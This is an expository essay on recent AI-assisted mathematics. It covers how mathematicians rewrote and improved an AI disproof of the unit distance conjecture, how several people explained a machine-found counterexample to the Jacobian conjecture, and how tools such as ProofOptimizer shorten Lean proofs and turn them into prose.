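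The last step turns a fixed advantage in each dimension into a fixed advantage in the exponent. *Sum-product, unit distances, and number fields* (Bloom, 2026) illustrates this with the set {0, 2, 3, 4, 7, 11, 12, 14}, whose members have 26 different sums but only 25 different differences. Lists of d members of this set have 26ᵈ sums and 25ᵈ differences, so for every d the number of sums is the number of differences to the power of about 1.012.

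Terence Tao explains why the grid falls short in *A digestion of unit distance constructions* (2026), a post on his blog What's new. Suppose a construction uses t primes of size about T in a field of degree D. Ignoring the losses from the discriminant, it has about n = T^(Dt/2) points, each with about 2^(Dt/2) = n^(log 2/log T) unit neighbours. D and t cancel, so the exponent depends only on T. Erdős's grid keeps D at 2, so it can grow only by using more primes, which makes T larger and the exponent smaller. The new construction keeps the same primes and raises D instead.

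### What changed in the rewriting

In the model's proof, no prime ideal appears to a higher power, so each conjugate pair gives only two choices. To outweigh the discriminant, the proof needs many primes that split completely, but forcing primes to split adds relations that could make the group finite. The proof meets both requirements by taking ℓ large, where ℓ is the number of primes like the 3, 5, …, 17 above. The discriminant bound r is then roughly e^(cℓ log ℓ), while about ℓ² other primes can split without making the group finite, which is enough to outweigh the discriminant.

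After reading this argument, Will Sawin noticed that one prime is enough if k is large. Alon and colleagues call the model's balancing "unnecessarily subtle" and leave it out of their version. Following a suggestion by Victor Wang, they also replaced the model's fields, whose symmetry groups have sizes that are powers of 3, with simpler ones based on powers of 2. But they stated their lemma about unit steps for any number of primes and any mixture of powers, so that others could improve the bound.

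Sawin (2026), in *An explicit lower bound for the unit distance problem*, made each step more efficient:

| | Model's proof | Companion paper's example | Sawin's paper |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Primes that supply the steps | Many, all splitting completely | Only 101 | 22 primes from 2 to 179 |
| Powers | First only | About 7.6 × 10¹⁷ | From 6 to 50 |
| Gain in the exponent | Not given | 6.24 × 10⁻³⁸ | 0.014114 |

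The gain of 6.24 × 10⁻³⁸ comes from the companion paper, although Devlin credits it to the chatbot. It also understates what the method can achieve. Alon and colleagues chose the smallest k that makes B greater than 1, so B exceeds 1 by less than 10⁻¹⁸. Roughly doubling k would make B about 2 and raise the gain to about 2.5 × 10⁻²⁰ without any new ideas.

The rest of the improvement was harder. Tao's count suggests using small primes, but the smallest primes that split completely tend to be very large. Sawin therefore allowed primes that split into only half or a quarter as many factors, which let him use 2, 3 and 5. He also found fields with smaller discriminants, a sharper bound on the class number and a way to count fewer classes.

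In his example, each dimension multiplies the bound on the number of points by about e^275, or more than 10¹¹⁹, and the guaranteed number of unit neighbours by about e^3.88, or 48.5. The gain is the ratio of the two exponents, 3.8822/275.055.

Sawin's paper is about as long as OpenAI's and longer than the proof in the companion paper. Readers who want to know why the conjecture is false should start with the companion paper's proof, but those who want a better bound need Sawin's paper.

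Sawin described his choice of primes and powers as far from optimal. *Optimizing Explicit Unit-Distance Lower-Bound Certificates* (2026) treated that choice as a problem for integer-optimization software. By early July, Tao's post on What's new gave the record gain as 0.03583. Sawin also proved that this way of counting cannot give a gain above 0.243, which is less than the 1/3 in the upper bound.

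### How good was the proof, and why had people missed it?

None of the nine contributors doubts that the result is important. Tim Gowers would have recommended it to the *Annals of Mathematics* without hesitation, and Jacob Tsimerman would have accepted it for any journal. Noga Alon calls it "an outstanding achievement". Arul Shankar finds the proof very "human" and credits the model with original ideas. Bloom was also impressed, but less so after he learned that the result was a counterexample and generalised Erdős's own grid.

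Mathematicians have offered several explanations for why nobody had found the disproof. Bloom lists what a mathematician would have needed: time for the problem, a serious wish to disprove the conjecture, faith that number fields would help, and enough knowledge of class field theory, the subject behind the Golod–Shafarevich construction. Daniel Litt blames a shared belief in the conjecture and the separation between specialties. Tsimerman had looked for a counterexample using number fields, at Boris Alexeev's suggestion, but kept their degree bounded. He considered letting the degree grow but found the idea "very scary", because so many choices about the primes and the size of the set then interact.

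Melanie Matchett Wood believes that if someone had gathered the same experts a month earlier to find a counterexample, they would have found one in a similar amount of time. She adds that nobody had a reason to do so. Her claim cannot be tested, and the experts who make such judgements have already seen the answer. Tsimerman warns that people are always tempted to call a proof obvious once it is finished.

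To make the question more precise, Gowers proposes measuring a proof's complexity by the shortest set of hints from which experts could reconstruct it. Since an expert could try every possible hint of k bits, he suggests a measure like 2ᵏ + t, where t is the reconstruction time. He also suggests that surprising hints should count for more.

Gowers's first hint for the unit distance problem is to look for a counterexample. Although the hint is short, he gives it extra weight because he had thought a little about the problem and never considered disproving it. The second hint is in effect to generalise the known construction, which leads from the grid to the Gaussian integers and other number fields. For the third, he consulted Sawin, who suggested trying fields of increasing degree while keeping the prime ideals bounded in size. Sawin thought this would help a lot but probably not reduce the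 rest to an exercise.

Gowers concludes that the complete list of hints would be fairly short. He guesses that Larry Guth and Nets Katz's solution of a related problem, on how few different distances n points can have, would need a much longer list. If so, AI may currently be best at problems whose proofs need few hints but take wide knowledge and a lot of patience to find. He admits that he is "speculating wildly" and doesn't expect any such limit to last. His hints also come from people who had read the proof, so they show how briefly it can be summarized, which may differ from how hard it was to find.

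### How someone might have thought of it

The companion paper explains why the construction works much better than it explains how someone would think of it. Sawin shows that the obvious approach, fixing a suitable field and using more and more primes as Erdős did with the Gaussian integers, gives the same main term in the bound whichever field is used. A mathematician who tried a few fields of larger degree would therefore see no benefit and no reason to let the degree grow.

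The model's reasoning contains part of a motivation for the proof. In a passage quoted by Alon and colleagues, the model observes that the best arrangements may as well have algebraic coordinates, possibly of enormous degree, and concludes, "Number fields deserve a closer look." Shankar reports that the model spent most of its effort on counterexamples and tried many ideas quickly before working methodically on the right one. But the public version of this reasoning is abridged. In one passage of OpenAI's summary, the model considers letting the degree grow and objects that the point set would grow as well, a difficulty similar to the one that discouraged Tsimerman.

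Later explanations gave better motivation for the proof. Bloom wrote his post for the person he was a month earlier, when he knew little algebraic number theory. The example with 26 sums and 25 differences gives a combinatorialist a reason to try many dimensions.

Tao describes a construction, found with Anthropic's model Mythos, that lies between Erdős's grid and OpenAI's construction. It adds i and the square roots of many primes to the rational numbers, and lets the degree and the number of primes grow together. It gives about n^(1 + c/log log log n) pairs, more than the conjecture's original form allowed, without using Golod and Shafarevich's theorem. Tao imagines a history in which someone found this construction first and then turned to Golod–Shafarevich fields to improve it. That would have been a natural route, but no person or model is known to have taken it.

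### Who could rewrite which part

Litt was brought in to check the proof because he knew the Golod–Shafarevich construction, and he soon convinced himself that the proof was correct. He had little experience with the unit distance problem, and Wood and Shankar had never come across it. Gowers, a combinatorialist, writes that he lacks the background in algebraic number theory to assess the proof in detail.

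A specialist in discrete geometry could have rewritten the step from a lattice to points in the plane, including the count of unit pairs. But replacing many split primes with one required knowing which number fields exist and how large their class numbers can be. Even Bloom's post for combinatorialists refers readers to the literature for the Golod–Shafarevich theorem. A number theorist could have made that change, but would have needed someone like Alon or Bloom to explain what geometers had tried and why they expected the opposite answer.

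The rewriting also supplied missing attributions. Alon and colleagues trace the argument in step 3 to an idea that Jordan Ellenberg and Akshay Venkatesh had used on class groups, and the control of split primes to Farshid Hajir, Christian Maire and Ravi Ramakrishna. Wood objects that the model's paper did not properly cite closely related work. She writes that people would assume a human author had discovered the ideas independently, but that a language model is in some sense "familiar" with all of that work.

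Bloom calls the original proof completely valid but says that people significantly improved it and are still needed to digest it and explore its consequences. He gives "a moderated yes" to the question of whether it improved anyone's understanding of discrete geometry. The proof showed that deep number theory matters there, but it brought no new geometric tools.

Mathematicians reused the idea almost at once. On 28 May, Schildkraut (2026) gave a talk at Stanford on joint work with Bloom, Sawin and Dmitrii Zhelezov. They used similar fields to disprove another Erdős conjecture, that a finite set of real numbers must have many different sums or many different products. Sawin also tried the method on Guth and Katz's problem about distinct distances. In that problem, each small prime contributes a factor only slightly above 1, instead of 2 or more, and he found no way to outweigh the discriminant.

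## Explaining where a counterexample came from: the Jacobian conjecture

Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic and Harvard, posted the counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture on X on 19 July 2026. It consisted of three polynomials with no accompanying argument, whereas OpenAI's disproof of the unit distance conjecture included an argument for why its point sets work. Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea* reports that Alpöge used Claude Fable 5, one of Anthropic's models.

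Ott-Heinrich Keller raised the conjecture in 1939. It concerns polynomial maps, which take n complex numbers and return n complex numbers, each a polynomial in the inputs. For example, the map that sends (x, y) to (x, y + x²) has a polynomial inverse, which sends (x, y) to (x, y − x²). The Jacobian matrix of a map lists its partial derivatives, with one row for each output. If the determinant of this matrix is nonzero at a point, the map is invertible near that point.

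If a polynomial map has a polynomial inverse, then by the chain rule the Jacobian determinants of the map and its inverse multiply to 1. The product of two polynomials is 1 only if both are constants, so the map's determinant is a nonzero constant. The conjecture is the converse, that a polynomial map whose determinant is a nonzero constant has a polynomial inverse.

### Checking the map

Alpöge's map F sends (x, y, z) to the three numbers

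F₁ = (1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy)

F₂ = y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy)

F₃ = 2x − 3x²y − x³z

The determinant is −2 everywhere. When x = 0, the rows of the matrix are (3yz + 7y³, 8y, 1), (3z + 12y², 1, 0) and (2, 0, 0), so the determinant is 2 × (8y × 0 − 1 × 1) = −2. For other values of x, a computer algebra system can expand the determinant and confirm that all the terms containing a variable cancel. This can also be done by hand, as shown below.

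The map nevertheless sends three different points to (−1/4, 0, 0): (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2).

At the second point, xy = −3/2, so 1 + xy and 4 + 3xy both equal −1/2. Then F₁ = −13/16 + 9/16 = −1/4, F₂ = −3/2 + 39/8 − 27/8 = 0 and F₃ = 2 + 9/2 − 13/2 = 0. The map sends three points to the same point, so it has no inverse and the conjecture is false in three dimensions. It is also false in every higher dimension, since one can add coordinates that the map leaves unchanged. The two-dimensional case is still open.

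In *Mathematicians grapple with a 'very rapid and very unsettling change'* (Roytburg, 2026), Kevin Buzzard says that somebody had checked the counterexample in Lean before he woke up the next morning. *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz, 2026) reports an independent check in another proof assistant, Isabelle.

None of these checks explains why such a map exists. Tao's blog post *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026) shows how surprising it is. For three polynomials of degree 7, the determinant can have degree 18, and making it constant means satisfying 1,329 equations. (The post gives 1,299, an arithmetic slip.) Tao compares this with the 120 coefficients of a single polynomial of degree 7. That somewhat overstates the mismatch, because a map has three components and Alpöge's have degrees 7, 6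 and 4. But even a count based on those degrees gives 679 equations for 239 coefficients. Akhil Mathew, the mathematician who suggested the problem to Alpöge, told Roytburg that one can check the map, "but it would be nice to be able to tell a story."

### Rebuilding the map from cubics

Two days after the announcement, Tao posted an explanation of where the counterexample came from that uses little algebraic geometry. He builds the map from the multiplication of polynomials in two variables, s and t.

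1. Take a linear polynomial L = as + bt and a quadratic Q = cs² + dst + et². Their product is the cubic ac·s³ + (ad + bc)·s²t + (ae + bd)·st² + be·t³. A typical cubic has three different linear factors, and any of them can play the part of L. So three different pairs (L, Q) give the same cubic, and multiplication is not invertible.
2. Multiplying L by a number λ and dividing Q by λ doesn't change the product. To remove this freedom, require a²e − abd + b²c = 1. The left-hand side is the resultant of L and Q, which is zero exactly when they share a root. The rescaling multiplies it by λ, so exactly one rescaled version of each pair qualifies, provided L and Q have no common root.
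3. Now multiplication is invertible near any given pair. A small change in the cubic moves its roots only slightly, and since L's root is separate from both of Q's, it is clear which root still belongs to L.
4. Five coefficients and one equation leave four dimensions, and Tao notes that this four-dimensional set is not equivalent to ordinary four-dimensional space. He therefore also requires the coefficient of s²t to be 1, so that ad + bc = 1. This leaves a three-dimensional set of pairs and three free coefficients in the cubic.

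It remains to label these pairs by three unrestricted coordinates x, y and z, and this is where Alpöge's strange coefficients come from. Let a = x. When x is not zero, the two equations determine d and e from b and c:

d = (1 − bc)/x and e = (1 + b − 2b²c)/x²

When x = 0, the equations reduce to bc = 1 and b²c = 1, so b and c must both be 1. This suggests writing b = 1 + xy and c = 1 + xk for some k. Then d is a polynomial, but the top of the fraction for e is −x(3y + 2k) plus multiples of x². For x² to divide it, 3y + 2k must be a multiple of x. Calling that multiple −xz, to match Alpöge's scaling, gives

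c = 1 − (3/2)xy − (1/2)x²z.

Multiplication then gives Alpöge's components, which are F₁ = be, F₂ = 2(ae + bd) and F₃ = 2ac. The recurring factor 1 + xy is b, and the −3 in F₃ is the only number that lets x² divide the fraction for e.

The constant determinant no longer looks like a coincidence either. By step 3, the map is locally invertible everywhere, so its determinant is never zero. Every non-constant polynomial over the complex numbers is zero somewhere, so the determinant must be constant. All 1,329 equations therefore hold without anyone having to solve them.

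The three points in Alpöge's example have a simple meaning in these terms. Their common image, (−1/4, 0, 0), stands for the cubic s²t − t³/4, which factorises as t(s − t/2)(s + t/2). Each point picks out a different factor:

| Point | L | Q |
| --- | --- | --- |
| (0, 0, −1/4) | t | s² − t²/4 |
| (1, −3/2, 13/2) | s − t/2 | t(s + t/2) |
| (−1, 3/2, 13/2) | −(s + t/2) | −t(s − t/2) |

The determinant can stay nonzero everywhere because the points never collide, even when two factors merge. Replacing the 1/4 with a small number ε² makes the factors t, s − εt and s + εt. Step 2 then forces x = ±1/(2ε) for the last two. As ε shrinks to 0, these two factors merge, but their points go to infinity, and only (0, 0, 0) is left.

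### What Tao could not explain

*Ramification divisors and twisted Nambu brackets of Keller maps* (2026) states the key idea well in one sentence: the points of the space are cubics with a marked simple root, and the map forgets the mark. Rebuilding the map also requires knowing which cubics to use.

That was the choice in step 4. Up to symmetry, there are only three kinds of linear condition to try, and they can be told apart by applying the condition's formula to the perfect cubes (αs + βt)³. The coefficient of s²t is 3α²β, which has a double root and a single root. The other two kinds give three different roots or one triple root. Only the double-root kind works, and Tao writes that he has no "completely satisfactory geometric explanation" for this. He shows by calculation that it works because bc = 1 and b²c = 1 happen to have a single common solution.

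*Divisors in projective bundles over the projective line* (2026) goes further and derives the double-root condition from a more general theorem about when such a space is equivalent to ordinary space. In geometric language, the condition is that a certain plane must touch the curve of perfect cubes without touching it to the next order. The paper credits Andy Jiang with the same condition, which he found with AI and posted in a comment one day after Alpöge's announcement. So an AI system probably deserves some of the credit for the explanation as well as for the map.

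### The same map from tangent lines

On 23 July, David Speyer described a different picture, which uses the tangent lines of a plane curve. Gao (2026) gives a self-contained account of it in *Counterexamples to the Jacobian conjecture in dimensions greater than two*.

The curve consists of the points (4w − 3w², w² − w³), and its tangent at w has direction (2, w). Moving γ steps along that tangent leads to

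X = 4w − 3w² + 2γ, Y = w² − w³ + γw.

Given X and Y, the possible values of w are the roots of w³ − 2w² + Xw − 2Y. Three tangent lines therefore pass through a typical point of the plane. After a change of variable, this cubic becomes Tao's, so choosing a tangent line amounts to choosing a factor.

The sweep of tangent lines has determinant 2γ, which is zero on the curve itself. Alpöge's map surrounds it with changes of variable that cancel the γ. Set γ = 2 − 3xy − x²z, u = 1 + xy and w = γu. The determinant of the whole map is the product of the determinants of its stages:

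| Stage | Determinant |
| --- | --- |
| (x, y, z) to (x, xy, x²z) | x³ |
| then to (x, γ, u) | 1 |
| then to (x, γ, w) | γ |
| then to (γx, X, Y) | 2γ² |
| then to (γx, X/(γx), Y/(γx)²) | 1/(γx)³ |

The product is 2. Alpöge lists the three components in reverse order, which changes it to −2. This hand calculation assumes that γx is not zero, but a polynomial that equals −2 wherever γx is nonzero equals −2 everywhere. The divisions in the last stage must also be exact, which restricts the coefficients of the curve and of γ.

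### An elementary derivation

Arno van den Essen, who had worked on the conjecture since 1985, wanted to know how someone could have found the map without AI. *An elementary way to find a counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (van den Essen, 2026) starts from a remark by his former student Stefan Maubach that the component F₃ of Alpöge's map factorises as x(2 − 3xy − x²z). A component of an invertible polynomial map cannot factorise. Any polynomial map with a constant nonzero Jacobian determinant and a component that factorises is therefore a counterexample, and proving this doesn't require finding two points with the same image.

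From there he makes what he considers the simplest choice at each step:

1. Take F₃ = x + x²y + x³z. It extends x + x²y, the simplest polynomial in two variables that factorises and could pass the first test for belonging to such a map. (A 1955 theorem by Arne Magnus rules out x + x²y in two dimensions.)
2. Let F₁ and F₂ contain z only to the first power. The determinant then has a z² part, a z part and a part without z.
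3. The z² part vanishes if z has coefficient u³ in F₁ and xu² in F₂, where u can be almost any polynomial in x and y.
4. The z part suggests taking u = 1 + λxy for some number λ, and writing the rest of F₁ and F₂ as y²p(u) and yq(u), with p and q of degree at most 2.
5. For the last part to be constant, λ must satisfy 9λ² + 12λ + 4 = 0. This is (3λ + 2)² = 0, so λ = −2/3, and all the coefficients of p and q follow.

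The result is Alpöge's map after rescaling the coordinates. Steps 1, 2 and 4 involve choices, while the numbers in step 5 are forced. Van den Essen gives a reason for each choice, which Tao and Speyer mostly don't attempt in their accounts. But he made the first choice while looking at Alpöge's F₃, and he admits that he at first thought it too much to hope that even x + x²y could be part of a three-dimensional counterexample. His paper shows that there was an elementary way to find the counterexample, but it is weaker evidence that a person would have kept following it without already knowing the result.

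### Further counterexamples

One day after the announcement, Alexis Gallagher produced an infinite family of three-dimensional counterexamples. For every whole number d ≥ 3, the family contains a map that sends d different points to a typical point of its image. The Next Web's *An AI just broke an 87-year-old maths problem* described Gallagher as a developer who used GPT-5.6 and reported that nobody had yet checked the family.

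The family came before Speyer's explanation, but the tangent lines make it easy to understand. Raising the degree of the polynomials that define the curve increases the number of tangent lines through a typical point. Gao replaces the plane curve with surfaces of higher dimension and finds new examples in four and five dimensions, with 5, 6, 10 or 12 points sharing an image. He proves that the four-dimensional ones are not three-dimensional counterexamples with an extra coordinate added, even after polynomial changes of variables. One of his five-dimensional maps, however, does reduce to a four-dimensional one in this way. Gao credits Claude Fable 5 with help on the proofs and the writing, and says the main idea is his own.

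The example also affected related problems. *Alpöge's counterexample to the JC, Economic Stabilization, and Zhao's Vanishing Conjecture* (2026) cites preprints from the same month with counterexamples to the Gaussian Moments conjecture and the Hessian conjecture, which is about maps made from the partial derivatives of a single polynomial.

Within four days, mathematicians were unpacking the counterexample and building on it. That is hard to reconcile with the opinion of Andrew Blumberg, a Columbia mathematician quoted by The Next Web, who argued that the counterexample reveals almost nothing. He contrasted it with the unit distance disproof, which mathematicians could unpack and build on. He was right that the counterexample itself contained no explanation.

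### How the model may have found it

Blumberg also suggested that checking many polynomials is easy for machines, but Tao's count makes a blind search implausible. A search within a well-chosen form is more plausible, since van den Essen's form leaves only a handful of unknown numbers by step 5. The hard part is choosing the form, and no published record shows how Fable 5 or Alpöge did that.

Bartosz Naskręcki, another mathematician, warned that the result did not come from a one-line prompt. Alpöge promised a full write-up. Aaron Lou, an OpenAI researcher, claimed that an internal version of Codex had found essentially the same map on its own. If so, the map may be less of a fluke than it looks, but Lou's claim doesn't explain how it was found either. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) lists this among several recent AI results for which outsiders cannot tell how much human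 insight guided the search.

Hacker News users tried to work out where the counterexample came from. j2kun passed on a suggestion that the starting point was a 1999 example by the Russian mathematician Vitushkin, which uses rational functions instead of polynomials. The suggestion came from a conversation with Claude, so it is only a guess. In *How to Get a Fable CoT for the Jacobian Conjecture Refutation*, another user, SonOfLilit, gave one copy of Fable the finished map and asked it for hints that didn't reveal the answer. A second copy tried to follow them, and SonOfLilit added or removed hints depending on how difficult the task proved. The successful runs show a route that the model can follow when given hints based on the answer. The original run had no such hints, unless Alpöge's prompts provided them.

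## Using software to shorten and rewrite proofs

Alpöge's counterexample came with no explanation, so mathematicians had to supply one. Many other AI-found proofs are instead far too long. Software can now cut some of the text and draft an explanation in prose. This work involves three separate jobs, which differ in how people can check the result and in what may get lost.

| Job | Check | Possible loss |
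| --- | --- | --- |
| Removing unused steps | Lean checks what remains | Side facts that the proof doesn't need but a reader might |
| Shortening a script | Lean checks the new script against the same formal statement | Intermediate facts and the reasons for them |
| Writing an exposition | A person reads it | Agreement with the checked proof, and so possibly correctness |

### The argument among Lean users in July 2024

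Lean users began arguing about this within two hours of seeing AlphaProof's olympiad scripts. In the forum thread that Wieser had opened, Adam Topaz asked whether the training shouldn't reward shorter proofs. Andy Jiang suggested a separate network for improving finished proofs, and thought this would probably be easier than finding them. The next day Jason Rute wrote that existing technology could probably clean up such scripts, because language models are very good at style and reworking a correct proof is likely much easier than making a new one.

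Jason Gross disagreed with Jiang. He imagined a brute-force proof of Fermat's last theorem for all numbers up to 10¹⁰⁰, though no computer could run such a check. Gross argued that cutting this proof down to the length of the real one would be about as hard as proving Fermat's last theorem in the first place. Rute replied that he only meant making a proof more idiomatic and understandable, not replacing it with a completely different one, and Gross accepted that.

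A much smaller example, the claim that n² + n is even for every whole number n below 100, shows why both had a point. Lean's tactic `decide`, which settles statements by finite computation, proves this in one word by checking every case. A person would write n² + n = n(n + 1) and observe that one of two consecutive whole numbers is always even, which proves the claim for every n.

Rute's kind of clean-up cannot improve the one-word proof, because it has no unused steps or clumsy notation. The only way to improve it is to find the factorisation n(n + 1), and anyone who finds that has proved the theorem from scratch, as Gross said. That is easy for this theorem, but Fermat's last theorem took more than 350 years to prove.

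The example also shows a problem with treating length as the goal. A program that only shortens proofs would keep `decide`, because a script that uses the factorisation is longer than one word. The script works for every n, but that generality isn't needed to prove a formal statement that stops at 100.

Gross thought that a system would need human proofs to learn what is idiomatic, but that it could learn to find shorter proofs by itself. He added that the amount of computation Lean needs to check a proof might be a slightly better target than length. Researchers at Meta later tried both targets.

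### How ProofOptimizer learned to shorten proofs

Gu, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025), in *ProofOptimizer*, describe a language model that learned to simplify Lean proofs without any human examples of simplification. The training went roughly like this:

1. The team started with problems that had written solutions. A model turned each solution into a Lean outline of a few main steps, and each step became a theorem of its own. Goedel-Prover-V2, an existing theorem prover, found proofs for 145,000 of these theorems.
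2. A fairly small model, with 7 billion parameters, wrote four shorter versions of each proof. Lean rejected the invalid ones, and the team kept the shortest of the rest.
3. The model trained on pairs of long and short proofs. The team used a pair only if the new proof was at least 20% shorter, so that the model would learn more than trivial edits.
4. The team repeated steps 2 and 3 with the shortened proofs, for three rounds in all.

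Another version was trained with reinforcement learning. Its reward was the fraction of the proof it removed, or zero if the resulting proof was invalid. It was better at shortening a proof in a single attempt, but its attempts were less varied, so extra attempts helped it less.

To shorten a new proof, the system first runs Lean's linter, a program that looks for flaws in code. The linter reports tactics that change neither the goal nor the known facts, and the system deletes those tactics. The model then writes many candidate proofs, Lean checks them, and the shortest valid one becomes the starting point for the next round.

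Gu and colleagues measure length in tokens, the small units into which a program splits Lean code, such as names and symbols. Comments and line breaks don't count, and a long name counts the same as a short one. Descriptive names, like those that helped readers of the proof for problem 728, therefore don't affect the measured length.

The team tested the system on proofs by Goedel-Prover-V2 from two collections of problems, miniF2F (mostly from school competitions) and PutnamBench (from an undergraduate competition). They also tested it on four proofs that Seed-Prover, a ByteDance system, wrote for problems from the 2025 olympiad.

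| Proofs | Tokens before | Tokens after | Reduction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| miniF2F, 194 proofs | 334 on average | 75 on average | 87.9% |
| PutnamBench, 75 proofs | 1,468 on average | 811 on average | 57.2% |
| 2025 olympiad, problem 1 | 36,478 | 20,506 | 43.8% |
| 2025 olympiad, problem 3 | 16,377 | 7,907 | 51.7% |
| 2025 olympiad, problem 4 | 29,147 | 14,531 | 50.1% |
| 2025 olympiad, problem 5 | 8,658 | 4,002 | 53.8% |

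The first two percentages overstate the system's performance a little, because they give every proof the same weight and short proofs are easier to shorten. The total amount of code fell by about 78% for miniF2F and 45% for PutnamBench.

Very little of this came from deleting unused steps. The linter alone shortened the miniF2F proofs by 9.2% on average and the PutnamBench proofs by 7.4%. The linter would also miss AlphaProof's unnecessary induction on 12, because that step does change something by splitting the goal in two.

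The olympiad proofs remain long even after shortening. Seed-Prover's script for problem 1 had 4,357 lines and 16 times as many characters as a written proof. If the character count fell by the same proportion as the token count, the shortened script is still about nine times as long as the written proof. The team used about 3,000 hours of computing on high-end graphics processors for each of the four problems.

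### What the shortened scripts leave out

One of the miniF2F problems gives three equations,

3a + b + c = −3, a + 3b + c = 9, a + b + 3c = 19,

and asks for a proof that abc = −56. The original script subtracts the first equation from each of the others to get b = a + 6 and c = a + 11. It then finds a = −4, b = 2 and c = 7 and multiplies them. It has 214 tokens, and the shortened version has 11. The short version states that a = −4 and leaves everything else to automatic tactics, so b and c never appear.

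Little is lost in this case, but the shorter script is no closer to the argument a person might want to remember, which is to add the three equations. This gives 5(a + b + c) = 25, so a + b + c = 5. Subtracting this sum from each equation in turn gives 2a = −8, 2b = 4 and 2c = 14. Gu and colleagues report that a significant number of miniF2F proofs shrink to one step, typically a call to a tactic such as `linarith`.

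A Putnam problem from 2015 shows a more serious loss. The sequence 1, 2, 7, 26, 97, 362, … starts at a₀, and each term after the first two is four times the previous term minus the one before that. The main task is to prove that 181 divides a₂₀₁₅.

The original script proves that aₙ₊₁₀ ≡ −aₙ modulo 181 for every n. Since a₅ = 362 = 2 × 181, it follows that 181 divides a₁₅, a₂₅ and so on up to a₂₀₁₅. The shortened script, which has 82 tokens instead of 324, proves by induction only that 181 divides every tenth term from a₅ onwards. Automatic tactics handle the step from each of these terms to the next.

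The new script is probably easier to follow, because it states exactly what the problem needs. But it no longer states the more general fact about signs, which is also the reason why the induction works. To recover that fact, a reader has to apply the rule for the sequence nine times, which gives

aₙ₊₁₀ = 151,316aₙ₊₁ − 40,545aₙ.

The first coefficient is 836 × 181, and the second is 1 more than 224 × 181. Modulo 181, only −aₙ is left.

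Some shortened proofs also took Lean much longer to check. According to Gu and colleagues, this usually happened when the model had replaced a method with a shorter but slower one, such as checking every case by brute force. So shortening a proof can replace an argument with a brute-force check, which is the opposite of the improvement Gross had in mind.

The team then tried something close to Gross's other target, minimising Lean's "heartbeats", a rough measure of computing effort, instead of length. On miniF2F the slow proofs disappeared, and the scripts were only slightly longer. But a proof that takes little computing effort to check can still be hard to understand. The factorisation n(n + 1) would score worse on this measure too if checking 100 small cases took Lean less effort.

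### Turning the script into prose

Even a short script still has to be turned into an exposition. *Almost all primes are partially regular* (2026) is a number theory paper based on Lean proofs that AxiomProver, an AI tool, produced from the statement of the main theorem without human help. The paper explains that writing a paper from Lean files "is not a matter of reformatting". The writers had to digest the script, reconstruct its ideas and decide which routine details to leave out. At first glance, the paper looks nothing like the machine's proofs.

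Lean checks none of those decisions. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (2026) argues that the prose that accompanies a valid Lean proof may be wrong unless one is a faithful translation of the other, and that no AI system can currently guarantee such a translation.

For example, suppose a chatbot writes that n² + n is even because n² and n are both even. That explanation fails for n = 1. Someone asks another AI system to formalize the argument for n below 100, and it proves the claim with `decide`. Lean accepts the proof, so the faulty explanation appears to have been formally verified.

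*Explorable Proofs* (2026) reports a milder version of this problem. It describes software that links written proofs to Lean proofs so that readers can explore individual steps. The AI agents that write the Lean versions sometimes structure the argument differently from the prose. The paper acknowledges that a wrong link could show readers incorrect mathematics, and that the formal backing might make the error more believable. For course materials, it suggests that teaching staff check the most important proofs themselves.

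One safeguard is to record which passage in the prose corresponds to which part of the code, as Sothanaphan did for problem 728. Someone still has to read both, but can do so one lemma at a time.

### Measuring readability instead of length

In the test of *Explorable Proofs*, undergraduate computer science students read relatively short proofs. The test measured some proxies for comprehension, but not whether the students could remember the proofs, apply them to new problems or construct related ones. The results may not apply to specialists reading a long proof in an unfamiliar field.

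The third round of First Proof tested AI systems on ten research problems with unpublished solutions. Jiang and colleagues report that thirty specialists reviewed anonymous answers in October 2026 and marked correctness and exposition separately. The leading system, ProofCouncil, passed on correctness for nine problems but got full marks for exposition on only four. These figures exaggerate the gap because full marks for exposition are a stricter standard than a pass on correctness, which allowed small, easily corrected errors. They do show that specialists can judge readability separately, though this takes far more work than counting tokens.

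*Lean Census* (2026) compares AI-generated and human-written Lean libraries using statistics that a program can compute. Proofs in the AI-generated libraries are longer and state more intermediate facts, and more of the text belongs to definitions and theorems that are used only once. But one-off proofs by mathlib contributors have a similar structure, so some of the extra length may come from writing a proof for a single use. *Lean Census* leaves open whether its statistics match what reviewers mean by quality.

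Length is a doubtful guide in any case. Intermediate facts make a script longer, but the one about signs in the Putnam problem was the fact most worth keeping. None of these three studies tested whether shortening a machine-found proof with software helps people understand it.

### Many versions of one proof

In January 2026, Tao wrote that he found the new ability to quickly write and rewrite expositions more interesting than the solution of problem 728. Even one readable paper normally takes a long time to write. When referees ask for changes, authors tend to revise individual lemmas rather than reorganise the whole paper, because reorganising is a lot of work and could easily introduce new errors.

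Tao thinks that combining AI-written text with formal checking could change this by letting people quickly produce versions of an argument for different readers, at whatever level of rigour they want, even if they did not find the argument themselves. He would still want one official paper that meets the highest standards, with looser AI-generated versions alongside it. He would prefer people to write its most essential parts, though he can see a case for leaving routine proofs to AI-generated text and Lean code.

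Problem 728 came fairly close to this arrangement. Aristotle did a simplifying run, and Sothanaphan rewrote and checked ChatGPT's drafts by hand. The looser versions carry more risk. Tao relies on proof assistants to catch mistakes in them, but this works only if the formal proof closely follows the new text. Otherwise, Lean may verify the theorem but miss an error in the explanation.

### How often people record AI rewriting

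Tao's wiki of AI contributions to the Erdős problems gives some idea of how people have used these tools. Jiang and colleagues counted its entries in September 2026, when the wiki was no longer being updated and its data ended at 30 June. They found formalizations of proofs or results listed on the wiki for 184 different problems, and AI help with rewriting or exposition for only 9.

The ratio of about twenty to one doesn't show that rewriting is that much rarer. The wiki includes entries selectively, mixes complete results with partial and incorrect ones, and doesn't record how many problems people attempted. Its categories also overlap. If a mathematician worked on a proof with a chatbot and also used it to redraft the text, the wiki might list the work only under human–AI collaboration, which covers 116 problems. The rewriting category also excludes rewriting done without AI.

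Formalization is also easier to notice than a chatbot's help with a draft, because it produces a Lean file that anyone can list. The chatbot's help isn't visible in the finished paper unless the author mentions it.

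## Recognising proofs that nobody has yet explained

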